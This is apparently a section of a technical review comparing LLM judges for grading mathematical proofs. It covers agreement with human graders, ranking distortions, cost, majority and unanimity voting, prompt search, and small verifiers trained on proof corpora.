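A simpler test is to grade the same proofs with another judge and see whether the ranking changes. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with ten models and 200 problems, from middle-school geometry to undergraduate analysis. Each model wrote one proof per problem. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other two were DeepSeek-R1-0528 and ByteDance's Doubao 1.6. The table's first three columns of figures give the pass rates under each judge.

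| Generator | Gemini | DeepSeek | Doubao | Gemini's rejections that Doubao passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | 59.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May) | 59.0% | 71.0% | 79.0% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 37.0% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 45% |
| o3 | 32.5% | 46.5% | 63.5% | 46% |
| Doubao 1.5 | 24.5% | 37.0% | 48.5% | 32% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 33.5% | 45.0% | 30% |
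| Qwen3-235B | 15.0% | 22.5% | 21.5% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.5% | 24.0% | 31.0% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January) | 14.0% | 29.0% | 33.5% | 23% |
| o1 | 14.0% | 31.0% | 38.0% | 28% |

Doubao gives much higher scores than Gemini, by up to 31 points, but the top six models keep the same order with all three judges. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models' relative performance is largely consistent.

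The judges disagreed about the order of the bottom four models. Gemini scored them within one point of each other, with Qwen highest and o1 tied for lowest. The other two judges both ranked o1 highest of the four and Qwen lowest, and Doubao scored those two 16.5 points apart. The rank correlation between Gemini's and Doubao's results is still about 0.89, because both judges put the top six models in the same order. Rank correlation can therefore be high even when judges order models with similar scores very differently.

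Uniform errors can't explain the change. If Gemini's verdicts were right and Doubao made the same errors on every generator, models with equal scores from Gemini would get about equal scores from Doubao. Gemini passed 28 of o1's proofs and Doubao passed 76, so Doubao must have passed at least 48 of the 172 that Gemini rejected, or 28%. Gemini passed 30 of Qwen's proofs and Doubao passed 43, so Doubao must have passed at least 13 of the 170 that Gemini rejected, or 8%. These minimum rates differ by 20 points, more than the 15-point difference in the worked example. With 200 proofs from each model, the gap in Doubao's scores is unlikely to be due to chance.

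The order at the top may have held because Doubao's disagreements with Gemini mostly helped the models that were already ahead. As the last column shows, Doubao passed at least 45% of the rejected proofs from each of the four strongest models, but the minimum share for the weakest was much smaller. Some gaps grew, whereas uniform errors could only have narrowed them. The June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro led Qwen by 44.5 points with Gemini as judge and by 58.5 with Doubao.

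None of this shows whether Doubao was too generous to o1 or Gemini was too harsh. Guo and colleagues found that when Gemini disagreed with human graders, it was usually too strict. It rejected one correct proof of the test for divisibility by 11 because the proof used standard facts about remainders that the problem hadn't listed. Some of the proofs that only Doubao passed were probably correct, and strong models may have written more of these. The human check doesn't settle the question, because it covered 240 proofs from four of the generators but none from o1 or Qwen.

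The scores in *BrokenMath* (2026), by Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, changed far less with the judge. The benchmark asks models to prove 501 false statements and measures how often they attempt a proof instead of pointing out the error. The usual judge, GPT-5 mini, and a second judge, Grok 4 Fast, both classified the responses of four models.

| Generator | False statements "proved", GPT-5 mini as judge | False statements "proved", Grok 4 Fast as judge |
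|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 28.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 39.6% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4 | 43.0% | 43.3% |
| o4-mini | 46.3% | 46.1% |

No score changed by more than 0.4 points, or about two responses, while models next to each other in the ranking were at least 2.8 points apart. Grok 4 Fast also did not grade its own responses or Grok 4's more leniently than GPT-5 mini did.

This is good evidence that cheap judges can rank models reliably on an easy task. The judge receives the original problem with the false version and only has to detect whether the response accepts the false claim, without checking a proof. On 240 responses labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini was correct 98% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 96%, far above the accuracy of any judge on olympiad proofs.

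*BrokenMath* also scores how well each model solves the original, true problems, and it uses an 8-billion-parameter judge for the proof questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 (48.7%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (48.5%) and Grok 4 (47.1%) are nearly tied. The comparison of judges covered only responses to false statements, so it provides no evidence that the order of these three is correct.

### Rankings based on accepted proofs

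Some benchmarks use the judge's verdict to decide which proofs to analyse further. On these benchmarks, uniform errors can reverse a ranking, though they can't reverse one based on pass rates.

When the same judge grades a weak model and a strong one, more of the weak model's accepted proofs are flawed. Suppose the judge passes 90% of correct proofs and 30% of flawed ones. If a model gets 93.4% of its proofs right, about 2% of its accepted proofs will be flawed. If it gets 34.3% right, about 39% will be. Any measurement of the accepted proofs will therefore partly reflect the flawed ones, and much more for the weaker model.

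*Not All Proofs Are Equal*, by Petrov and colleagues, shows how large the effect can be. It introduces ProofRank, a benchmark that compares pairs of proofs on qualities such as conciseness and freedom from heavy calculation, then turns the results into ratings. ProofRank normally compares only proofs that have passed a correctness check. In one experiment, Petrov and colleagues removed the check and recalculated four of the ratings for 13 models.

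The rating changes closely followed the models' accuracy. The five most accurate models lost points on 18 of their 20 ratings, and the other eight gained points on 26 of their 32. The two exceptions among the five most accurate were the conciseness ratings of two Gemini models, which had been the lowest in the table. The top-rated model changed on three of the four qualities.

GPT-5.6 Sol, whose accuracy was 93.4%, fell from second to seventh in the ranking of how well models avoid heavy calculation. It lost 376 points, which would lower its chance of winning a comparison from 50% to about 28% against an opponent whose rating stayed the same. Step-3.5-Flash, whose accuracy was 34.3%, gained 326 points and took first place. Many of its incorrect solutions looked simple and concise because they were high-level arguments that left out the difficult work.

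Removing the check is equivalent to using a judge that passes every proof, which is the extreme case. A small judge that rejects most flawed proofs would distort the ratings less, but a judge doesn't have to pass every proof to distort them. Petrov and colleagues found similar trends when they kept only solutions with the right final answer but allowed gaps in the reasoning, the flaws that small judges miss most often.

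### When correct proofs are rare

On very hard problems, almost all the proofs are flawed, so a model's score depends mainly on how many flawed proofs the judge passes. Mahdavi and colleagues found this when they used GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, to grade 48 attempted proofs by GPT-OSS-120B, 24 for each of problems 5 and 6 of the 2025 USAMO. GPT-5 passed seven, all of which had critical errors.

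GPT-5, the judge, was right about 41 of the 48 proofs, or 85.4% (the paper prints 87.2%). Its errors would have given GPT-OSS-120B a score of 14.6%, although that model solved none of the problems. Giving GPT-5 a reference solution didn't fix this, and neither did a majority vote over five runs. GPT-5 was much stronger than the generator, so using a frontier model as the judge doesn't rule out this kind of error.

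With p = 0, the pass-rate formula reduces to q = b, so two models that can't solve any of the problems would be ranked entirely by how often the judge passes their flawed proofs. The ranking is nearly as sensitive to these errors when the models solve a few problems. Suppose Model A proves 5% of the theorems and Model B proves 2%, and the judge passes 90% of correct proofs from both and 10% of A's flawed proofs. Model B will rank higher if the judge passes more than about 12.5% of its flawed proofs.

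Detecting a difference that small would take about 2,600 human-graded flawed proofs from each model. Comparing the models by human grading alone would take about 590 proofs from each, so on a benchmark this hard, having people grade the proofs takes less work than establishing that the judge is fair.

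## When cheap judges match frontier judges, and what each costs

The best evidence for cheap judges comes from Grayzel, who gave every judge a reference solution and compared its pass-or-fail verdicts with human grades. In that test, the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human graders slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.7 did, at about a hundredth of the price.

### Grayzel's comparison

The judges read a problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof from IMO-GradingBench, along with a general description of the grades 7, 6, 1 and 0, but not the marking schemes for individual problems. A score of 6 or 7 counted as a pass, whether it came from a judge or a human. Grayzel used one random sample of 200 proofs to choose three cheap judges and their settings, and another 200 to compare them with two frontier judges. The second sample covered 30 problems, and human graders had passed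 57 of its proofs.

| Judge | Pass agreement | Correct proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Cost per proof | Cost of 8,000 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 91% | 14% | $0.0016 | $13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 79% | 11% | $0.0035 | $28 |
| Majority of the three cheap judges | 85.5% | 89% | 16% | $0.0087 | $69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 93% | 17% | $0.162 | $1,298 |
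| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 84.0% | 89% | 18% | $0.143 | $1,144 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default | 84.0% | 95% | 20% | $0.035 | $283 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 91% | 25% | $0.0036 | $28 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0% | 0% | $0 | $0 |

The two acceptance rates follow from the agreement and F1 scores that Grayzel published. They matter because small judges without a reference solution err mainly by accepting flawed proofs. Here GPT-OSS-120B accepted 20 of the 143 flawed proofs and Opus accepted 25. Gemma-4-31B still had this weakness, accepting 36.

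DeepSeek-V4-Flash did less well than its agreement suggests, because 71.5% of the proofs in the sample are flawed, which favors strict judges. It rejected 12 of the 57 correct proofs, while Opus rejected 4. Its balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with 88% for Opus and 89% for GPT-OSS-120B.

GPT-OSS-120B can't have memorised the human grades, because OpenAI released it three months before the benchmark appeared.

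### What the test of "no worse" establishes

A small study often finds no significant difference between two judges that do differ, so Grayzel used a non-inferiority test. Grayzel set the margin, the largest shortfall a user would tolerate, at 5 percentage points of pass agreement, or 10 proofs in 200. The test compares two judges on the same proofs and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. The cheap judge passes if the whole interval lies above −5 points.

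GPT-OSS-120B was 2.0 points ahead of Opus (interval −2.0 to +6.0) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 0.5 points ahead (−3.5 to +4.5), so both passed. Both also passed against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemma-4-31B failed against Opus, with a difference of −6.0 points (−9.5 to −3.0).

The test makes a gap of more than 5 points between the cheap and frontier judges unlikely. Naik and colleagues found an average gap of 6 or 7 points without reference solutions. A gap of 2 or 3 points could easily remain, so the test doesn't show that the cheap judges are equally good or better.

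GPT-OSS-120B's 87.5% was also the best of its four runs, which averaged 85.1%. With that average, its difference from Opus becomes −0.5 points (−4.3 to +3.4), and it still passes, but more narrowly. DeepSeek's average, 88.1%, was higher than its first result. Proofs of the same problem aren't independent, so Grayzel repeated the analysis by resampling whole problems, and every judge that had passed passed again. The frontier judges ran only once, and only on these 200 proofs, because of their cost.

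The result also covers only pass/fail verdicts. On the 200 proofs, Opus and Gemini's rankings were closer to those from the human scores, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.72, against 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges. The cheap judges reached 0.70 to 0.74 on all 1,000 proofs, so the difference may be due to the sample, but there are no comparable figures for the frontier judges on the full set. Grayzel considers a frontier judge safer for anyone who needs graded scores.

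### How much money a cheap judge saves

Replacing Opus with GPT-OSS-120B would save nearly $1,300 on the 8,000-proof benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro's default setting had the same pass agreement as its high setting at a quarter of the cost, and replacing it would save only $270. For a benchmark maker who grades each model once, this saving is small compared with the cost of writing the problems and checking the judge against human experts. It matters more in systems that generate, criticise and revise proofs in a loop, because the judge runs at every step.

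Reducing reasoning effort is a poor way to save more money. On the first sample, GPT-OSS-120B's pass agreement was 84% at the highest effort but 72% at minimal effort, barely above the 69% or so that failing every proof would have scored. Gemini, however, used about four times as many reasoning tokens at its high setting without any gain.

Grayzel paid these prices in May 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. The host may affect the verdicts as well as the price. Gemma's verdicts varied least between runs, with one host serving it about 93% of the time, while DeepSeek's varied most, with its requests spread over ten hosts. Three judges are too few to establish a link, but a benchmark maker can eliminate any differences between hosts by always using the same one.

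### Combining three cheap judges

Grayzel picked the three cheap judges partly because their biases differed in direction. Gemma scored proofs about half a point too high and DeepSeek about 0.8 points too low, and Grayzel expected a majority vote to cancel these biases out. In the comparison above, the vote matched Opus but did worse than GPT-OSS-120B alone and cost about five times as much.

Grayzel then ran the three judges on all 1,000 proofs, 341 of which humans had passed, and compared the majority rule with a unanimous rule, which passes a proof only if all three judges do. In the table, precision is the share of passed proofs that the humans also passed, and recall is the correct-proof acceptance rate.

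| Judge or rule | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs among them | Precision | Recall | Pass agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 508 | 183 | 0.640 | 0.953 | 80.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 423 | 120 | 0.716 | 0.889 | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 340 | 63 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 87.3% |
| Majority of three | 418 | 107 | 0.744 | 0.912 | 86.3% |
| All three | 310 | 45 | 0.855 | 0.777 | 87.9% |

Requiring unanimity instead of a majority rejects 62 more flawed proofs, but also 46 more correct ones. Someone collecting proofs to train a model might accept that trade. A benchmark maker would have less reason to, because rejecting correct proofs also distorts scores.

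All three judges passed 45 of the flawed proofs in this collection, whereas they would have passed only about three if they erred independently. Because their mistakes overlap so heavily, adding judges removes fewer errors than one might hope. Gemma's vote changes almost nothing under the unanimous rule, since DeepSeek and GPT-OSS-120B together give the same verdict as all three on 999 of the 1,000 proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues likewise found that combining different judges generally failed to beat the best single judge at selecting proofs.

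Grayzel noticed the advantage of unanimity only after seeing some of the results, so the 600 proofs outside both samples served as a further test. The recorded prediction was that unanimity would have the highest agreement of the combined rules. Unanimity scored 87.3%, the same as the majority vote and slightly below DeepSeek alone (87.8%), but its gain in precision recurred.

The unanimous rule also gave steadier results. Over four runs on the 200-proof sample, the standard deviation of its pass agreement was 0.9 points, compared with 2.2 for GPT-OSS-120B alone. Running GPT-OSS-120B three times and requiring three passes is cheaper and works nearly as well. This raised the model's agreement from 85.1% to 88.8%, for about half a cent a proof.

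Even under the unanimous rule, about one pass in seven (45 of 310) was a proof that the human graders had failed. The human graders may have been wrong about some of these. When GPT-5.5 regraded 25 of them without seeing the earlier grades, it passed 10. On a harder benchmark where only 5% of the proofs were correct, more than 60% of the unanimous passes would be flawed if the judges kept the same acceptance rates.

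### A different order on another collection

On ProofBench, the three cheap judges finished in the opposite order.

| Judge | Kappa, IMO-GradingBench | Kappa, ProofBench | Correct proofs passed, IMO-GradingBench | Correct proofs passed, ProofBench | Flawed proofs passed, IMO-GradingBench | Flawed proofs passed, ProofBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.717 | 0.609 | 81% | 61% | 10% | 5% |
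| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.668 | 0.684 | 89% | 86% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.604 | 0.730 | 95% | 85% | 28% | 8% |

All three judges passed smaller shares of both the correct and the flawed proofs on ProofBench. The change hurt DeepSeek, which was already strict, and helped Gemma, which had been too lenient. These are single runs, and Gemma's lead over DeepSeek is 11 verdicts out of 435, so the new order is uncertain. But DeepSeek's acceptance rate for correct proofs fell too much for chance to explain.

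Calibrating a judge on one collection and using the result to correct its scores on another can make those scores less accurate. DeepSeek passed 16.8% of the ProofBench proofs, while the experts passed 21.6%. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with DeepSeek's error rates from IMO-GradingBench gives (0.168 − 0.096) / (0.812 − 0.096), or about 10%, which is further from the experts' figure than the uncorrected 16.8%.

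The unanimous rule again raised precision, from 0.786 to 0.887, but lowered recall from 0.819 to 0.585. Grayzel did not run a frontier judge on ProofBench, so the finding that cheap judges are no worse than frontier ones is based only on the 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench.

### Whether the reference solution closes the gap

Grayzel suggests that a reference solution reduces the work a judge has to do, which would explain why small judges did worse in the study by Naik and colleagues. But Grayzel never tested the judges without a reference, and the two studies differ in several other ways.

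| | Naik and colleagues | Grayzel |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | No | Yes |
| Human score that counts as correct | 7 | 6 or 7 |
| Main measure | Balanced accuracy | Pass agreement |
| Small judges' reasoning effort | Lower in the main comparison | Highest available, or the model's default |
| Small judges | GPT-OSS-20B and 120B, Qwen3.5-35B and 122B | GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma-4-31B |
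| Frontier judges | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

GPT-OSS-120B also matches Opus in balanced accuracy, so the choice of measure doesn't explain its success. The different pass marks might explain part of it. Reasoning effort could explain more, because it changed GPT-OSS-120B's agreement by 12 points, about twice the average gap between small and frontier judges.

Dekoninck and colleagues compared the same judges with and without a reference solution on the 292 test proofs of the Open Proof Corpus. With the solution, accuracy changed by between −2.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +4.7 for R1-Qwen3-8B, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Still, the pattern somewhat supports Grayzel's explanation, because GPT-5 lost 0.3 points and Qwen3-235B gained 3.1, which narrowed the gap between them from 7.5 points to 4.1. A reference solution may help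 weak judges more than strong ones, but it didn't close the gap in this test.

On ProofBench, Ma and colleagues gave each judge a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither, and measured how far its scores were from the experts' on a 0–7 scale. The table gives the mean absolute error in points.

| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
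| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.63 | 1.86 | 1.35 | 1.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.95 | 3.19 | 3.19 | 3.21 |

The marking scheme helped most judges far more than the reference solution did. Without either, DeepSeek-R1's error was 1.13 points larger than GPT-5's. A reference solution alone widened that gap to 1.34, while a marking scheme cut it to 0.28. For Qwen3-235B, the reference alone halved the gap. Llama-3.1-70B still scored proofs more than 3 points too high whichever material it was given, so a judge needs some ability before extra material can help.

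These results make it less likely that the reference solution alone explains Grayzel's finding, because the cheap judges in that study matched frontier judges without the marking scheme, the more useful of the two aids. Newer models and more reasoning probably contributed. The comparison is indirect, though, since a judge's score can be far from the human score and still fall on the same side of the pass mark.

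The marking scheme's advantage comes partly from the experiment's design. The experts had graded with the same schemes, so a judge that used them worked from the same point values for each step. When Ma and colleagues replaced the schemes with new ones generated by the same model and prompt, o3's error with both the reference and a scheme rose from 0.96 to 1.16. That is still better than its error of 1.33 with the reference alone, but the scheme's benefit fell by about half.

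A judge seems to need these aids most when it can't solve the problem itself. On problems where o3's own proofs scored 2 or less, o3 as judge gave scores 1.4 points higher without the aids than with them. On problems it could solve, its scores were 0.9 points lower without them. Without a solution to compare with, it had trouble judging how much progress a proof had made.

The aids also matter when the generators are weak, because bad proofs are easy to grade only for a judge with information about what a good proof should contain. Ma and colleagues had experts grade two small models' proofs of 36 problems, and about 70% of the proofs scored zero. DeepSeek-R1's average error in grading these proofs was 0.75 points with both aids, lower than on ProofBench, and 3.65 points with neither, higher than on ProofBench.

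*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two computer-science exams, also found large effects from both a reference solution and reasoning. Removing the reference solution raised the average error of the cheap model Gemini Flash-Lite from 3.34 points to 4.13, and its totals went from 1.78 points too low on average to 3.30 too high. Turning on reasoning, with the reference in place, cut the average error to 2.05 points.

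However, seven of the eight judges in the table above did worse with both aids than with the marking scheme alone.

Ma and colleagues' final judge, ProofGrader, uses o3 with both aids and takes the median score of five runs, which lowers the error to 0.93. It follows the marking scheme flexibly, giving equal credit for valid alternative methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better with instructions to follow the scheme literally. Splitting the grading into two stages, first a verdict with a list of errors and then a score, helped o4-mini but made o3 worse. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the material it was given and then the instructions for using that material.

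When ProofGrader chose the best of 16 attempts at each of 29 problems, human graders gave the chosen proofs an average of 4.14 points out of 7, close to the 4.62 that perfect choices would have earned. A version of o3 that could answer only "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48, because it couldn't distinguish a partly successful proof from a worthless one. Good agreement on passes and fails therefore doesn't guarantee that a cheap judge can choose the best proof.

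### Equal accuracy without equal treatment

In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were almost equally accurate as judges when they had both aids, with average errors of 1.34 and 1.36 points. Their bias varied across the three generators. The last three columns of the table show how many points each judge added to or subtracted from each generator's average score.

| Generator | Experts' average score | Judge: o3 | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge: DeepSeek-R1 |
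|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.86 | −0.37 | −0.09 | +0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.53 | +0.31 | +1.42 | +0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.82 | −0.07 | +0.45 | +0.99 |

The experts ranked o3 first. Adding each judge's bias to the experts' average scores puts Gemini 2.5 Pro first under all three judges, including o3. Gemini leads o3 by about 1.2 points when Gemini is the judge and by 0.4 when DeepSeek-R1 is. If the judges had been uniformly lenient, DeepSeek-R1, the weakest generator, would have gained the most.

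Self-preference may partly explain why Gemini marked its own proofs generously, but not why the other two judges also favoured them over o3's. One possible reason is that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes, so its proofs may resemble them more closely than o3's do. Ma and colleagues didn't test this.

Pass agreement can hide the same kind of difference, and Grayzel's main comparison can't show whether it does. That comparison uses IMO-GradingBench, which contains proofs by many of Google DeepMind's internal models. Luong and colleagues describe each entry as a problem, a solution and a grade, with no generator named, so researchers can't calculate a judge's acceptance rate for each generator. ProofBench entries do include the generator's name, but Grayzel's check on that dataset was too small to be conclusive.

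GPT-OSS-120B had the highest agreement of any judge in Grayzel's comparison, but Petrov and colleagues rejected it and two other cheap judges after trying them for ProofRank. They found the three either too inaccurate or significantly biased towards certain models, but didn't specify which fault GPT-OSS-120B had. Both findings could be right, since a judge can agree with human graders as often as Opus does and still make most of its mistakes in one generator's favour.

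## Improving small judges with better prompts and training

Naik and colleagues argue that small judges can find most errors in proofs but don't do so reliably when given a general grading prompt. If they are right, better prompts should improve small judges without changing the model. The other approach is to train the model on proofs with known verdicts. Both approaches can raise accuracy, in some tests to the level of a frontier judge, but the gains from training often shrink on unfamiliar proofs.

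### Searching for prompts that expose errors

To test their claim, Naik and colleagues took 140 flawed and 60 correct proofs from IMO-GradingBench. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write and revise prompts for GPT-OSS-120B until, for nearly every flawed proof, at least one prompt led the model to the real error. One of the 12 resulting prompts tells the judge to look for a small counterexample to every lemma. Another uses the judge's tendency to repair proofs by telling it to work out what would have to change to make the proof correct, and to reject the proof if anything would.

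Together, the 12 prompts found all but 3 of the 140 errors (the paper's introduction says all but 5). With the same prompts, GPT-OSS-20B found 137 errors and Qwen3.5-35B found 90. About 15% of their reports didn't match the known errors, so the true totals are probably nearer 117 and 76. The evidence for hidden ability is therefore strong for the GPT-OSS models but weaker for Qwen3.5-35B, which missed nearly half the errors in 12 attempts at each proof.

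Some of the 140 known errors may be wrong. GPT-5 mini identified them using reference solutions and marking schemes, and Naik and colleagues checked only 15 by hand. Even if all 15 were right, as many as 18% of the 140 could be wrong at the 95% confidence level. GPT-OSS-120B also decided whether its own reports matched GPT-5 mini's descriptions.

The search may also have fitted the prompts to these 140 proofs. Claude Code had instructions to keep the prompts general, but the lemma prompt includes a warning against a specific false claim about removing an edge from a star-shaped graph. That claim probably came from one of the proofs.

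Finding an error with at least one of 12 prompts is also much easier than judging a proof correctly. On the full IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B rejected 37.3% of the correct proofs when given the strictest prompt. A judge that rejected a proof whenever it found an error with any of the prompts would reject at least that many.

### Twelve calls and a vote

Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search, this time for prompts and a voting rule that would maximise balanced accuracy on the same 200 proofs. They then compared the best candidates on 400 others and kept the winner. It calls the judge 12 times for each proof, using eight different prompts:

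- a general grading prompt, run five times
- seven specialised prompts, run once each, which check individual steps, individual claims, the conditions of each theorem used, whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem asked, and so on.

The proof passes if at least eight of the 12 calls accept it. The five general calls can block a proof if they all reject it, but they can't pass one unless at least three specialised prompts also accept it. Unlike most of the error-finding prompts, several of the specialised prompts also tell the judge to forgive gaps that are trivial to fill.

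The largest reported gains were for Qwen3.5-35B on ProofBench. Its balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% with its best single prompt to 85.2%, which was higher than that of the frontier judges. Its self-consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The method improved all four small judges, even though Naik and colleagues had tuned it only on GPT-OSS-120B. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the 12 calls passed 14% of flawed proofs, the same share as Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning passed only 5%, but it rejected more correct proofs.

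The comparison favours the small judges, because the frontier judges got one call with a general prompt and might also have improved with 12 calls. The IMO-GradingBench figures include the 200 proofs used in the search, so the results on the other collections are better evidence that the method works on new proofs.

The variety of the prompts matters. When Naik and colleagues merged all the instructions into one long prompt, the judge did only about as well as with an ordinary prompt. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times also did worse than the varied set. For GPT-OSS-120B, however, raising the reasoning effort improved balanced accuracy at least as much as the varied set did, so it is a sensible first step for a benchmark maker.

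Twelve calls to GPT-OSS-120B cost about 2 cents a proof at the price Grayzel paid, or $154 for 8,000 proofs. Grayzel's judge had a reference solution, which shortens the work. In tests by Mahdavi and colleagues on ProofBench, GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 12,700 tokens per verdict without a marking scheme and 6,700 with one. If the cost rises in proportion, judging 8,000 proofs without a reference solution would cost nearly $300, about as much as one call per proof to Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default setting. That would still be far less than the cost of Claude Opus 4.7, but most of the saving over the cheapest frontier option would be gone.

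### Errors that voting leaves behind

Voting works well on errors that vary independently from call to call. Suppose each call passes 90% of correct proofs and 30% of flawed ones, and every error is an independent accident. The chance that at least eight of 12 calls pass a proof is then

- 99.6% for a correct proof
- 0.9% for a flawed proof.

With 12 calls, GPT-OSS-120B still passed 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones. The calls must share many of their errors, because combining 12 calls with independent errors would produce an almost perfect judge.

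A judge could also pass 30% of flawed proofs on average by always passing 14% of them and passing each of the rest with a probability of about 19%. Voting would then remove nearly all the errors on the rest, but none on the 14% that always pass. Varied prompts help because they can let the judge detect a flaw that it would always miss with a single prompt, but the vote will still be wrong if the judge misses the flaw under most of the prompts.

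Counting votes also discards the reasons behind them. Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that when a judge assessed a flawed proof several times, at least one assessment often identified the mistake, even when most missed it. They had the judge compare its assessments and choose the best one. On ProofArena, this raised the share of correct proofs among those GPT-OSS-120B passed from 46% to 54%, but lowered the share of all correct proofs that it passed from 99% to 91%.

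A much stricter rule did more harm. GPT-OSS-120B had to check each step of a proof separately and pass the proof only if every step passed. Its acceptance of correct proofs on ProofBench fell from 79% to 36%, because one mistaken objection anywhere in a long proof was enough to fail it.

### Training on human verdicts

Dekoninck and colleagues trained R1-Qwen3-8B on 1,733 human-graded proofs from the Open Proof Corpus and called the result OPC-R1-8B. They used reinforcement learning. The model wrote ten assessments of each proof and earned a reward for each verdict that matched the human grader's, and training made the rewarded assessments more likely.

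On the corpus's 292 test proofs, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8% for a single run and from 71.3% to 88.1% for a majority vote of five runs. With 88.1%, the 8-billion-parameter model matched Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the test problems appeared in training, but the test proofs came from the same generators and the same kinds of competition as the training proofs. On other proofs, the gains were much smaller or disappeared.

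| Test proofs | Before training | OPC-R1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Open Proof Corpus test set | 70.7% | 83.8% |
| Putnam competition | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| ProofVerifier test set | 71.6% | 64.6% |
| ProofRank sample | not given | 71.5% |

The third row comes from *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used its own set of 238 proofs to test OPC-R1-8B. The model did worse than the one it was trained from, which suggests that what it learned was partly specific to the Open Proof Corpus. The result doesn't prove that training damaged its mathematical judgement, because *ProofVerifier* was presenting a rival judge and the paper's graders may have applied a different standard from the one OPC-R1-8B had learned.

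For the last row, Petrov and colleagues compared OPC-R1-8B's verdicts with those they had settled by examining disagreements between judges. They attribute its low score to harder problems and stronger generators, whose wrong solutions are more convincing. In a similar comparison on the same sample, checking only whether the final answer matched the known one agreed with GPT-5.4's verdicts 73.0% of the time. OPC-R1-8B, which read the proofs but didn't have the known answers, did no better than this check.

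### What the training teaches

Mahdavi and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the same corpus. Before training, its F1 score on ProofArena was 37 with the Open Proof Corpus prompt and 69 with the strict GIMO prompt. After training with each prompt separately, the scores were 69 and 65 respectively. Training nearly removed the model's dependence on the prompt, but the best trained judge scored no higher than the untrained model with GIMO.

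To test whether the model had become better at mathematics or just stricter, they gave it solutions to 19 hard problems with known numerical answers. Half the solutions to each problem had the right answer, so a judge that passed solutions at random would have a precision of 50%. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Precision | Right-answer solutions passed | Wrong-answer solutions passed |
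|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, Open Proof Corpus prompt | 60.4% | 67% | 44% |
| Trained, Open Proof Corpus prompt | 62.6% | 17% | 10% |
| Untrained, GIMO prompt | 64.9% | 16% | 8% |

The trained judge passed far fewer solutions, whether their answers were right or wrong, but those it passed were hardly more likely to have the right answer. Precision rose by 2.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. Some of the right-answer solutions it rejected probably had real gaps, so those rejections were correct. But a judge that had learned to check the mathematics should have become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that it learned mainly to be stricter and to recognise signs of a poor proof, such as missing justifications.

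### Small verifiers trained in 2026

Two later projects tried to make training more general by using more varied or more precise data. Yang and colleagues assembled 20,904 training examples from several competitions, with proofs by people and by four language models. Some of the model-written proofs were new attempts, and others were reference solutions that a model had reworded or completed with missing steps.

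To reduce the amount of human grading, three language models labelled the model-written proofs. They gave five verdicts on each proof, and only proofs on which all five agreed were kept. People then checked samples from each combination of competition, generator and method, and rejected 12 of the 30 combinations they audited. In the accepted combinations, the labels agreed with human verdicts 94.3% of the time on average. The checking took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours to grade every proof by hand.

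| Parameters | Before training | ProofVerifier |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 71.6% | 76.8% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% | 79.0% |
| 32 billion | 72.5% | 82.4% |

These are accuracies on the 238 proofs mentioned above, where GPT-5 mini scored 74.6%. The 8-billion-parameter version improved without simply becoming stricter. Its results by type of error imply that the share of flawed proofs it accepted fell from about 56% to 43%, while it still passed about 90% of correct proofs. Accepting that many flawed proofs still makes it a poor choice of judge for a benchmark.

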